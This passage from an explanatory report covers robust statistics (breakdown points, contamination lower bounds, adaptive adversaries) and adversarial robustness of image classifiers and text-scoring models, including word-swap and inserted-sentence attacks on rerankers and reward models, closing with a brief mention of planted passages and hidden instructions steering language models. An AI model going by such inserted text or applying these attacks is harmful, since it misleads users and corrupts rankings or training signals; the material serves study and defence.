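Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, think breakdown should be defined as the number of outliers an estimator can tolerate before its accuracy gets worse, rather than before its error becomes infinite. For their own estimators of d coefficients, this number is on the order of d times the noise variance, however many readings there are. Beyond that number, the error rate is the share of outliers in the data. By this measure, a method that fits ten coefficients to a million readings tolerates perhaps dozens of outliers without losing accuracy, rather than half a million.

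Full efficiency also depends on the model being right. When Maronna and Yohai replaced the normal errors with ones from a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, using 10 predictors and 200 readings, the Bondell–Stefanski estimator was 89% efficient and the MM-estimator was 94% efficient. The difference between 95% and 100% on exactly normal data is therefore a poor reason for choosing an estimator. Beran's method needs a complete model of the distribution, and for continuous data it also needs a density estimate that depends on how much the statistician smooths it.

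A penalty that levels off also makes the estimate harder to compute. It can have many local minima, while least squares has one minimum and a formula for it. Sun and colleagues note that finding the best minimum exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. They use gradient descent from random starting points, which finds the best minimum with high probability when the sample is large.

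### The best exchange among divergence estimators

Beran's estimator belongs to a large family that chooses the model density with the smallest divergence, or discrepancy, from the data. Roy and colleagues asked in July 2026 which member has the lowest variance for a required breakdown point. Their class has two numerical settings, α and β, and an increasing function ψ (unrelated to the ψ of M-estimators). With β = 1, the estimator minimises

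ψ(∫f^(α+1))/(α + 1) − ψ(average of f(xᵢ)^α)/α.

A reading where the model density f is close to zero adds almost nothing to the average, so the method downweights readings that are improbable under the model.

For fixed α and β, Roy and colleagues derive an optimal ψ, the power function (x^φ − 1)/φ with

φ = −log(1 + β/α) / (β log(1 − ε*)),

where ε* is the required breakdown point. With α = β = 1, φ is 1 for a breakdown point of 1/2 and 2.41 for 1/4. The formula does not depend on the model or on where the bad data lie. In their argument, the breakdown requirement limits how fast ψ can grow, a faster-growing ψ has a lower variance, and the power function grows exactly as fast as the limit allows. They consider the worst case over data distributions, because no ψ is best for all of them.

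The result is narrower than "universally optimal" suggests. It does not determine which α and β to use. It holds only if the bad data have a density that is not too concentrated, which for continuous data excludes an opponent who repeats one value. It also has no bearing on the sleep data, since every ψ gives the same estimate when the task is to locate the centre of a distribution of known shape.

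The proof has a more serious problem. For positive β, the variance formula omits a term that is in the paper's own influence function. Some of the variances the paper reports are below the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance any regular estimator can have in large samples. Until someone repeats the derivation with the missing term, the optimality claim for positive β is doubtful.

### Why the limit is one half

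None of these estimators has a breakdown point above 1/2, because they are all equivariant. An equivariant estimator of location shifts by the same amount as the data, so if every patient had slept λ hours longer, the estimate would be λ hours higher.

Davies and Gather (2005) derive the limit from this property in *Breakdown and groups*. Suppose sample A keeps five of the ten sleep readings and replaces the other five with copies of the first five shifted up by λ. Sample B is all of A shifted down by λ, so it contains the same five original readings and copies of them shifted down by λ. Each sample differs from the real data in only five places. Equivariance requires the estimates for A and B to differ by exactly λ. If λ is huge, they can't both stay near the original estimate, so replacing five of ten readings is always enough to break the estimator. For n readings, the breakdown point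 is at most (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n.

Similar arguments give upper limits on the breakdown points of other estimators. For regression with n readings and d coefficients, the largest possible breakdown point is (n − d + 2)/2, rounded down, then divided by n. With 200 readings and 10 coefficients, that is 48%. For measures of spread, the limit depends on how many readings are identical. If 40% of the readings have the same value, the limit is 30%.

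### Estimators that never break down

Without equivariance, the ceiling on the breakdown point no longer applies. An estimator that always returns the same number ignores the data, so corrupted readings cannot change it, and its breakdown point is 1. Oja's contribution to the published *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) calls such an estimator "stupid", but more sensible estimators can also have a breakdown point of 1. Davies and Gather take an ordinary estimate T from n readings and cut it off at −n and n. For large samples this makes no difference on clean data, and the result can never be infinite. But with the ten sleep readings, the estimate could still be wrong by many hours without formally breaking down. Cutting off the estimate is more useful when the statistician knows in advance what range the answer must lie in.

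In *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, He (2005) thought that cutting off the estimate satisfied the definition of breakdown but defeated its purpose. He advised statisticians to follow "the spirit, not the letter" of any such definition, and saw little reason in most applications to aim for the highest possible breakdown point. Genton and Lucas preferred a new definition, under which an estimator has broken down when the sound data can affect its value in only a limited number of ways. Under this definition, a constant estimator has a breakdown point of 0.

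Davies and Gather replied in their *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) with the example of German insurers, who must by law use prescribed life expectancies. If the prescribed figure for men were always 75, the insurers would notice the effect but survive. A figure of 65 would ruin them. They argued that the size of the error is what matters, and that a constant can be close to the truth. This is a fair objection to the new definition, but it also shows that a breakdown point of 1 tells us little about an estimator, since constant estimates of 65 and 75 both have it.

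The limit of 1/2 also depends on the kind of data. When each reading is a yes or a no, the natural symmetry swaps the two answers, and no shift can push the estimate to infinity. Davies and Gather cite estimators of the probability of a yes that respect this symmetry and have a breakdown point of 1. Counting yes-or-no answers from ten passages is closer to this case than to measuring hours of sleep. A majority vote can still be wrong when most of the passages are corrupt, but that limit does not come from Davies and Gather's theorem.

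Davies and Gather doubted that equivariance fully explains the limit, even for the median. Their proof requires the bad readings to be an exact shifted copy of the sound ones. If the sound readings are 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3 and the bad ones are 1.51, 1.8 and 1.3, all shifted by λ, an equivariant estimator can be designed to detect the original pattern and stay with the sound readings. The median still breaks down. Rousseeuw (2005) found this unconvincing. He argued in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* that breakdown concerns the worst case, so one sample that causes it is enough, and that the median's failure on the altered sample follows from other simple properties, for example, that raising a reading never lowers the median.

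Rousseeuw is right about an opponent who can replace readings with anything. Davies and Gather were considering problems such as computer vision, where a few points on a straight line may be recognisable among 99% noise because the noise does not happen to form another line. An equivariant estimator can survive far more than 50% bad data there, but it loses that advantage if an opponent can copy the good data.

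## Which losses can no estimator avoid?

If a fixed share of the readings is bad, every estimator has a worst-case error that more data can't remove. When 10% of normally distributed readings are bad, the smallest possible worst-case error is 0.14 standard deviations, which the median achieves. This limit applies to every estimator, equivariant or not, because bad readings can make two different true values produce exactly the same data.

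### Two truths that produce the same data

Suppose a sleeping drug works for either 4/9 or 5/9 of patients, and a tenth of the records are false. If it works for 4/9 and every false record reports a success, the share of successes is 0.9 × 4/9 + 0.1, which is 1/2. If it works for 5/9 and every false record reports a failure, the share is 0.9 × 5/9, which is also 1/2. Collecting more records would not help distinguish the two cases. An estimate of 1/2 is wrong by 1/18 in both cases, and any other estimate is wrong by more in one of them.

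The two cases form an indistinguishable pair, meaning two states of the world that produce the same observations but require different answers. The answers need not be numbers, so the argument also applies to an AI agent that should act differently in the two states.

How far apart the two truths can be depends on the total variation distance between their distributions of sound readings. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and for the drug it is 1/9. In Huber's model, an adversary with a share ε of the readings can hide any distance δ up to ε/(1 − ε). To see why, let p₀ and p₁ be the two densities. At each point, take the higher of the two. The resulting curve has an area of 1 + δ. The adversary aims for the density

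(1 − ε) × max(p₀, p₁).

If p₀ is the truth, the sound readings supply (1 − ε)p₀, and the adversary adds readings wherever p₁ is higher, to bring the total there up to (1 − ε)p₁. If p₁ is the truth, he does the same with p₀ and p₁ swapped. Both cases produce the same curve, (1 − ε)max(p₀, p₁). The area under it is (1 − ε)(1 + δ), which equals 1 when δ = ε/(1 − ε), so he has just enough readings. If δ is smaller, he has some left over and can place them identically in both cases.

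Two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and centers Δ apart have a total variation distance of 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives

Φ(Δ/2) = 1/(2(1 − ε)).

At ε = 10%, the two centers are Δ = 0.28 apart, so any estimate has an error of at least 0.14 in one of the two cases.

The median does no worse than this. When all the bad readings are far out on one side, the median shifts by b, where (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2. Δ/2 satisfies the same equation, so b = Δ/2. Huber showed in 1964 that the median has the smallest maximum bias of any equivariant estimator of location, as *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) recounts. By the two-point argument, dropping equivariance does not help unless the statistician knows something about the center beforehand. For example, a rule that always returns the first of the two centers has no error in one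 case but an error of 0.28 in the other.

| Share of bad readings ε | Unavoidable bias, in standard deviations | Clean readings with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 6,200 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 230 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 51 |
| 20% | 0.319 | 10 |
| 30% | 0.566 | 3 |
| 40% | 0.967 | 1 |

(The last column is the number of clean readings whose mean has a standard error equal to the bias.)

When 40% of readings are bad, an unlimited number of readings gives about the same accuracy in the worst case as one sound reading. With a known spread and 10% bad readings, Huber's 95% efficient estimator has a worst-case bias of 0.18, not much above the minimum, so these figures don't justify accepting the median's 57% extra variance on clean data.

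The data don't reveal which row of the table applies. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, note that nobody can estimate ε without some restriction on the bad readings. In the drug example, clean records of a drug that works for exactly half of patients would also show an even split. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) gives the general condition for contaminated data to look exactly like clean data from a false distribution, which is that the false distribution is nowhere lower than 1 − ε times the true one. Two normal distributions with different centers never meet this condition, because the false density is too low far out in one tail. A very large sample could therefore show that something is wrong with the readings, but not in which direction they mislead.

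### Adding the floor to ordinary sampling error

The same three authors turned the two-point argument into a rule for any statistical model. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved that the worst-case error is at least of the order of the larger of two quantities. One is the error that would remain on clean data with the same number of readings. The other is the largest gap between two parameter values whose distributions are within ε/(1 − ε) of each other. For the center of a normal distribution in p dimensions, this gives a squared error of order

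max(p/n, ε²).

The larger of the two terms equals their sum, up to a constant factor. For small ε, contamination therefore adds little error until the number of bad readings is on the order of √(np). With 10,000 readings of a single quantity, that is about 100 bad readings.

When error is measured in total variation, estimators can also reach this floor, up to a constant, for a wide range of models. The method in *A General Decision Theory* compares two candidate distributions by finding the set of values that are more probable under the first, then checking whether the observed share of readings in that set is closer to the first candidate's prediction or the second's. Bad readings can shift this share by at most ε. If the candidates are more than 2ε apart, the chance of choosing wrongly shrinks exponentially with the sample size. For candidates 0.3 apart with 10% bad readings, the two error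 probabilities sum to at most 3% with 1,000 readings and 0.02% with 2,000. A tournament of these comparisons then picks the best of many candidates. The statistician does not need to know ε to use this method.

### A higher floor when extreme readings may be genuine

For normal data, the floor is proportional to ε because sound readings are rarely far from the center. If the statistician knows only that the readings have finite variance, the floor is of order √ε, which is much higher when ε is small.

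In one data set, 80% of the readings are 0, 10% are −3.2 and 10% are +3.2, and a tenth of all the readings are bad. Either the cluster at +3.2 is false and the sound readings have a mean of −0.35, or the cluster at −3.2 is false and their mean is +0.35. The sound readings have a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Nothing in the data favors either explanation, so any estimate is off by at least 0.35 in one of the two cases, which is two and a half times the minimum error for normal data. In general, when a fraction ε of the readings is bad, this construction gives a minimum error of √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) standard deviations. At ε = 1% that is 0.10, eight times the minimum for normal data. Normal data avoid this problem because only about one sound reading in 700 is as far out as 3.2 standard deviations, so a cluster of 10% there would obviously be false.

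Peng, Prasadan and Neykov (2026), in *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise*, show that the order √ε is exact for finite variance, provided ε is below some constant and the sample is large enough. They also show that the floor drops back to order ε if the noise is symmetric or the statistician knows its distribution. In the example, the sound readings have a cluster on one side only. Symmetry would rule out both explanations, and a known distribution would show which side the genuine cluster is on. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) gives a floor of order ε√log(1/ε) for sub-Gaussian readings, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's but whose shape is unknown.

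This explains why Lecué and Lerasle's estimator tolerates so few outliers before it loses accuracy. They allow heavy-tailed noise, so the squared error from contamination is of order ε instead of ε². This error exceeds the sampling error, which is of order d/n, once there are about d outliers, where d is the number of coefficients. For normal data the threshold is √(nd), which is far higher when n is large.

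### Why hidden contamination does limited harm

An adversary who wants to move the mean a long way has to use readings that stand out. *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) explains this in general terms. A set of readings is resilient if deleting any small part of it barely changes its mean. More precisely, every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the readings must have a mean within distance s of a fixed point μ.

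Suppose 90 of 100 readings are sound and form a resilient set. The statistician finds any 90 readings that form a resilient set and reports their mean. This set may include all ten bad readings, but it shares at least 80 readings with the sound set. The shared readings make up at least eight ninths of each set, so by resilience their mean is close to the means of both sets. The two sets' means are therefore close to each other.

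The same argument bounds the error for large samples. Deleting the highest ninth of a normal sample lowers its mean by 0.21 standard deviations, so the estimate is wrong by at most 0.43, about three times the error that no estimator can avoid. If we assume only that the variance is finite, deleting a ninth of the readings can shift the mean by 0.35, so the error is at most 0.71, twice the minimum from the three-cluster example.

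If the adversary places his readings far from the rest, the chosen set excludes them, so he has to blend them in to have any effect, and that effect is small. This limit holds only when the answer is an average to which each reading contributes a little. But one ordinary-looking sentence in a document can change a language model's whole answer.

Resilience is a property of groups, which matters in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a typical sound reading is about ten standard deviations from the center, so a single bad reading at that distance looks ordinary. But if a tenth of a large sample consists of bad readings at that distance in one direction, they move the mean by one standard deviation. They are conspicuous as a group because deleting them moves the mean back.

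### High dimensions and limited computation

For normal data the floor does not rise with the number of dimensions, but it becomes harder to reach. Taking the median of each coordinate separately allows contamination to shift the estimate by 0.14 standard deviations in every coordinate, which is a distance of 1.4 standard deviations in 100 dimensions. Tukey's median, the point that maximizes the smallest share of readings on either side of any plane through it, avoids this growth. Chen and colleagues prove that its contamination error is of order ε in any dimension when ε is below 1/5. But finding this median requires a search over all directions, which takes too long in high dimensions. Faster algorithms achieve an error of order ε√log(1/ε) on normal data.

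Some losses can be avoided only with an impractical amount of computation. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies regression in which each response y is corrupted with probability ε but the predictors x are always sound. A corrupted y has less effect on the estimated slope when x is large, so the statistician can use only observations with large x and raise the cutoff as the sample grows. The error then falls to zero, though very slowly, even if ε stays at 10%. (The method fails if an adversary can choose which responses to corrupt, because he would choose those with large x.) With many predictors, the method requires an exhaustive search, and the paper gives strong evidence that no fast algorithm can reduce the error below the usual order ε.

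Such evidence rules out broad classes of algorithms but not every algorithm. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe a different problem in which a fast method needs far fewer samples than one of these arguments implies.

### Adversaries who have seen the data

An oblivious adversary chooses the bad readings before anyone draws the sample. An adaptive adversary sees the sample, then picks which readings to replace and with what. Both may know the estimator and the true distribution.

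An adaptive adversary can move the median further than Huber's model allows. If he can replace 10% of the readings, he removes readings from below the center and adds false ones far above it. The new median is then the 60th percentile of the sound sample, which is 0.25 standard deviations too high, compared with 0.14 under Huber's model. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, prove that when the share ε of readings replaced is above 1/4, such an adversary can hide a total variation distance of almost 2ε in large samples. The extra harm comes from choosing which sound readings to remove. An oblivious adversary, who does not see the sample, does the same damage if he can move a share ε of the distribution's probability wherever he likes.

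Peng and Neykov also show that k corrupted readings out of N reduce the useful sample to N − 2k. Suppose the adversary can replace 400 of 1,000 readings. He leaves 200 alone, works out how plausible they make each possible value of the mean, and picks a value at random, weighted by plausibility. He then replaces 400 of the remaining 800 readings with readings generated from that value. The other 400 still come from the true mean, so the 800 readings support both values equally and don't help to choose between them. The expected squared error is therefore at least half of what 200 clean readings would give.

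The two kinds of adversary require the same order of sample size for estimating a mean, but not for testing whether the mean of a normal distribution is zero. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) found that in very high dimensions, a test that withstands an adaptive adversary needs about 1/ε times as many readings as one that withstands an oblivious adversary, ignoring constants and logarithms. The usual test measures the length of the sample mean, and an adaptive adversary, who has seen the sample, can align his readings with its random noise. Fast algorithms appear to need the larger sample in both cases, so the gap seems to disappear for them. For testing between two fixed distributions, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds that the two adversaries require comparable samples after a slight change in ε.

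Blanc and Valiant (2024) prove in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that any method that works against an oblivious adversary also works against the corresponding adaptive one if the statistician collects a larger sample and runs the method on a random part of it. This works because the adversary can't tailor his changes to a selection the statistician hasn't made yet. The sample may have to be much larger, since in their bound its size grows with the fourth power of the original size.

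An adaptive adversary unavoidably increases the number of draws needed for some problems. Suppose a statistician draws uniformly at random from an unknown set to estimate its size. Repeated values help because a smaller set produces more of them. If the set has m members, roughly √m draws suffice against an oblivious adversary who can only delete draws. An adaptive adversary can delete the few repeats, and the statistician then needs roughly m draws. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) gives a more extreme case, a class of distributions that statisticians can learn when an oblivious adversary adds data but not when an adaptive one does.

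Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret may partly defend against people who plant bad examples in it, but Blanc and Valiant conclude that secrecy adds little robustness. Their conclusion holds if plenty of extra data is available, but is less persuasive for a small sample that nobody can enlarge.

An adversary's ignorance helps the estimator most in regression. If the errors in y are unrelated to x, they add noise without biasing the slope. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite results that the slope can then be estimated to any desired precision, given enough data, even as the corrupted fraction ε approaches 1.

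### When most of the data are bad

No single estimate is reliable once half of the readings can be a shifted copy of the rest, as in Davies and Gather's proof. A statistician can still produce a short list of answers that includes a good one, an approach called list-decodable learning. Steinhardt and colleagues credit a 2016 study of crowdsourcing with first showing that estimation is possible in this setting, and Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) with extending the result to estimating means and to other problems.

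If 20% of the readings are sound and form a resilient set, the adversary can use the other 80% to build four imitations of it, so a list with fewer than five answers can miss the true mean. The method in *Resilience* covers the data with at most 2/α nearly separate resilient sets, where α is the fraction of readings that are sound, and lists the mean of each, which here gives at most ten candidates. At least one of the sets overlaps substantially with the sound readings, which limits how far its mean can be from the true one. For normal readings, the guarantee allows an error of almost nine standard deviations. A random choice from the list is this accurate at least 10% of the time.

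A statistician can use a small trusted sample to choose from the list. Suppose two candidates in 1,000 dimensions are 50 standard deviations apart. A single trusted reading would be a poor estimate by itself, since it typically lies about 32 standard deviations from the center. But choosing between the candidates requires only the reading's position along the line that joins them, where it varies by about one standard deviation. One trusted reading is therefore almost always enough to identify the right candidate, and the untrusted readings supply the rest of the precision.

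## Do image classifiers lose accuracy when trained against adversarial examples?

So far, image classifiers trained to resist small hostile changes have recognised fewer ordinary pictures than similar classifiers trained without that protection. The average drop in accuracy ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. A 2018 theorem shows that some drop can be unavoidable, but only if the attacker can make the evidence for one class look exactly like the evidence for another. Real pictures seem to meet that condition only in part, and more training data recovers some of the lost accuracy.

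### A small change to every pixel

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice can make a neural network misclassify a picture. A picture altered this way is called an adversarial example. In the usual threat model, the attacker may change every pixel value by at most r. (Most papers write ε for this limit, but here ε is the contamination fraction.) On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, r is normally 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to full brightness. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of test pictures it gets right when they are unaltered, and its robust accuracy is the share it gets right whatever change the attacker makes within the limit. Researchers can only estimate robust accuracy by running strong attacks, so the true figure may be lower.

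This is almost the reverse of Huber's contamination model, in which a few readings can be anything and the rest are sound. Here every reading may be slightly wrong and none is far off, so downweighting distant readings doesn't help. If someone had recorded all ten sleep readings 0.1 hours too high, the mean, the median and every other equivariant estimator would also be 0.1 hours too high.

The main defense is adversarial training. For each batch of pictures, the training program searches for the allowed changes that most increase the network's error, usually in several small steps. It then adjusts the network to do better on the altered pictures. With a ten-step search, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as usual, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

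Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured how adversarial training affects accuracy on unmodified images. Their CIFAR-10 network trained without adversarial examples had an accuracy of 92.2% on these images.

| Largest change r | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
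|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.0% | 69.9% | 89.6% |
| 4/255 | 0.1% | 57.8% | 86.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 41.9% | 79.6% |

In Anscombe's terms, the premium at 8/255 is 12.6 points of accuracy and the protection is 41.9 points.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues suspected that no training method could avoid this loss of accuracy, and proved it for an artificial example. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

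Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature matches the label's sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. Its sign is therefore right 99.9% of the time, and a classifier that uses the average is more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to r = 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The average then gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

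The theorem covers every possible classifier for this example. If r is at least 2η and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate has at most 76%.

The 19% comes from the inputs on which the two kinds of evidence conflict. On clean data the reliable feature is wrong for 5% of inputs, and there the weak features point the other way. A classifier with 99% accuracy can make errors on only 1% of all inputs, so it has to follow the weak features in at least four fifths of these conflicts. The attacker then reverses the weak features of every input. This creates the same conflict in the 95% of inputs whose reliable feature is right, and nothing distinguishes these inputs from the clean conflicts. The classifier follows the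 weak features in at least four fifths of them too, and is now wrong. It gets at most a fifth of 95% right, which is 19%. (In the other 5%, every feature points to the wrong label. A classifier that got these right would make far too many errors on clean data.)

The theorem depends on the premise that r ≥ 2η, which lets the attacker make an input of one class look exactly like a clean input of the other. With a weaker attacker, the conflict can disappear. For example, if there are 40,000 weak features and r is 0.015, or half of η, their average is right 99.9% of the time even under attack. The theorem also needs p to be below 1, since otherwise the reliable feature would be enough. It holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly, so it doesn't depend on a shortage of data.

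Adversarial training on this example produces a classifier that ignores the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave some weight to pixels that were barely related to the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. So adversarial training is also a form of downweighting, but it downweights individually weak evidence rather than readings that are far from the rest.

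### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real pictures do not satisfy the premise. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any one pixel value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two pictures with different labels are 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly seven times the usual r of 0.031. The closest such pair is about three times r apart in a set of house numbers, once three faulty examples are removed, and 36 times r apart in a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

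They also proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect clean and robust accuracy. It assigns each picture to the class containing the nearest possible picture. A change of at most r leaves a picture within r of its own class and no closer than r to any other. Building this classifier would require knowing every picture that could belong to each class, so the proof shows only that it exists.

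The measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because in high dimensions almost any two points are far apart in at least one coordinate. If we draw 50,000 inputs from the artificial example with 10,000 weak features, the closest pair with different labels will typically differ by more than 4 units in some feature, over thirty times the required 2r of 0.12. This sample easily passes the separation test, yet the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues note that the example is not separated in their sense, because normal distributions have unlimited tails, and that they measured samples rather than whole distributions. But we can't tell from a sample whether the distribution it came from is separated.

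Human vision is better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that people are already such classifiers if they can't see the changes to a picture. This is mostly right. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people pictures altered to fool a robust network, and estimated that about 10% no longer fitted their original label. In one, a change of 8/255 had turned a horse into something that people would not call a horse. The classes are therefore closer together than the distances between training pictures suggest. People can still see the right answer in the other 90%, so the theorem can't explain why networks get those pictures wrong.

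### How much of the loss comes from too little data?

Networks trained against attacks do much better on their training pictures than on new ones. One of Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had a robust accuracy of 93% on its training pictures and 44% on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, improved both clean and robust accuracy. On the house numbers, it raised one network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalisation as the difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and stresses the amount of training data.

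Extra training examples can make a model worse even when their labels are correct. Raghunathan and colleagues show how this happens with a linear model that has three weights, whose true values are 1, 0 and some third number. The only ordinary training example determines only the third weight. Training picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to 0. An altered example is then added, which correctly shows that the first two weights sum to 1. The smallest values that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. This brings the first weight closer to its true value but makes the second, which was correct, wrong. The total error rises if the second feature has more than three times the variance of the first in the test data. With enough varied examples, the model would recover the true weights and the added error would disappear.

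They then used an ordinary network to guess labels for 500,000 extra pictures, and trained a second network adversarially on those pictures and the original ones.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |

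Among networks trained on the same data, the extra pictures cut the accuracy lost to adversarial training from 7.9 points to 4.6. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend, with adversarial training helping on very small training sets and hurting on larger ones. Both trends can occur, as in work by Min and others that Raghunathan and colleagues cite. There, when models are trained against a weak attacker, the loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing, but it persists if the attacker is strong enough to change the right answer.

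### Clean and robust accuracy in 2026

Robust networks have improved a great deal since that exchange. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the main public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each test.

| Test (largest change) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average loss against similar ordinary models |
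|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

(The last column averages over all the robust models on each test.)

The last column is the fairer measure of the accuracy lost for robustness, because the best ordinary models often differ in design from the robust ones. It is still rough, because Bunzel had to use a related design as the baseline for about half of the models. When he leaves those models out, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points. The few robust models that beat their baseline did so by at most 0.4 points.

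None of these models is newer than 2024, but later work has not changed the figures much. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) tested four leading robust ImageNet models, and the best had 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that improves both accuracies, but it compares the method with earlier adversarial training, so it doesn't show that adversarial training no longer lowers clean accuracy. More computation is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance on CIFAR-10 with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as their best model used.

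Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, built a network from coupled oscillators and report 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Because the network starts from a random state, they had to use a different version of the standard attack, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 75.3% above. The network's clean accuracy is lower than that of large adversarially trained networks. When they gave each oscillator four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell sharply.

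Robustness to small changes is also weak evidence of how a model will handle other kinds of input. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the models' answers. Each model matched people's choices on its own disputed pictures about half the time, no better than guessing. The majority view of the other participants matched a person's choices about 86% of the time.

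### Training text-scoring models against one attack and testing them on another

Text has no exact counterpart to a slight change in every pixel, and attackers can alter it in many ways. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that score text. These included retrievers, which find passages for a search query, rerankers, which put those passages in order, and reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during training. They trained each kind of model against several attacks and tested it on all of them. The table gives their results for rerankers.

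| Trained against | Word-swap attack succeeds (average steps) | Inserted sentence raises score | Ranking quality without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% (62) | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Word swaps | 88.3% (178) | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| Small numerical changes | 97.6% (76) | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Inserted text | 100% (52) | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| All of these and typing errors | 94.5% (151) | 0.3% | 62.4 |

The word-swap attack replaces words or parts of words in an irrelevant passage until the passage ranks first or 512 steps have passed. The small numerical changes, which are the closest equivalent to the image attack, apply to the numbers the model uses to represent words. Training against these changes barely affected how often an inserted sentence raised a passage's score. Training against inserted text almost eliminated this effect but made word swaps slightly easier, except in reward models, where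 it made them harder. Combining the methods protected against both attacks, though word swaps still succeeded in most cases.

Unlike the image classifiers, these models lost almost no performance on clean data. The combined training slightly improved retrievers and rerankers, and lowered the average score of reward models only from 63.3 to 62.9. Chatbots trained with the more robust reward models also gave better answers in comparisons by another language model.

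The loss of accuracy may have been small for two reasons. Training against word swaps mostly delayed the attacker, so it gave limited protection. Training against inserted text gave nearly complete protection, but the inserted sentences were random and unrelated to the passage, so a model that ignores them loses no useful evidence. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the weak features were the best evidence available. The same is true of some of the untrusted text that a language model reads, so ignoring that text could reduce accuracy more.

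## How much corrupted text does it take to change a language model's answer?

One wrong example among eight, or one planted passage, can change a language model's answer. Yet OpenAI's recent models resist more than 95% of the hidden instructions in the company's own tests. Neither result gives a breakdown point, because the weight a language model gives a piece of text depends on its content.

### What counts as one reading

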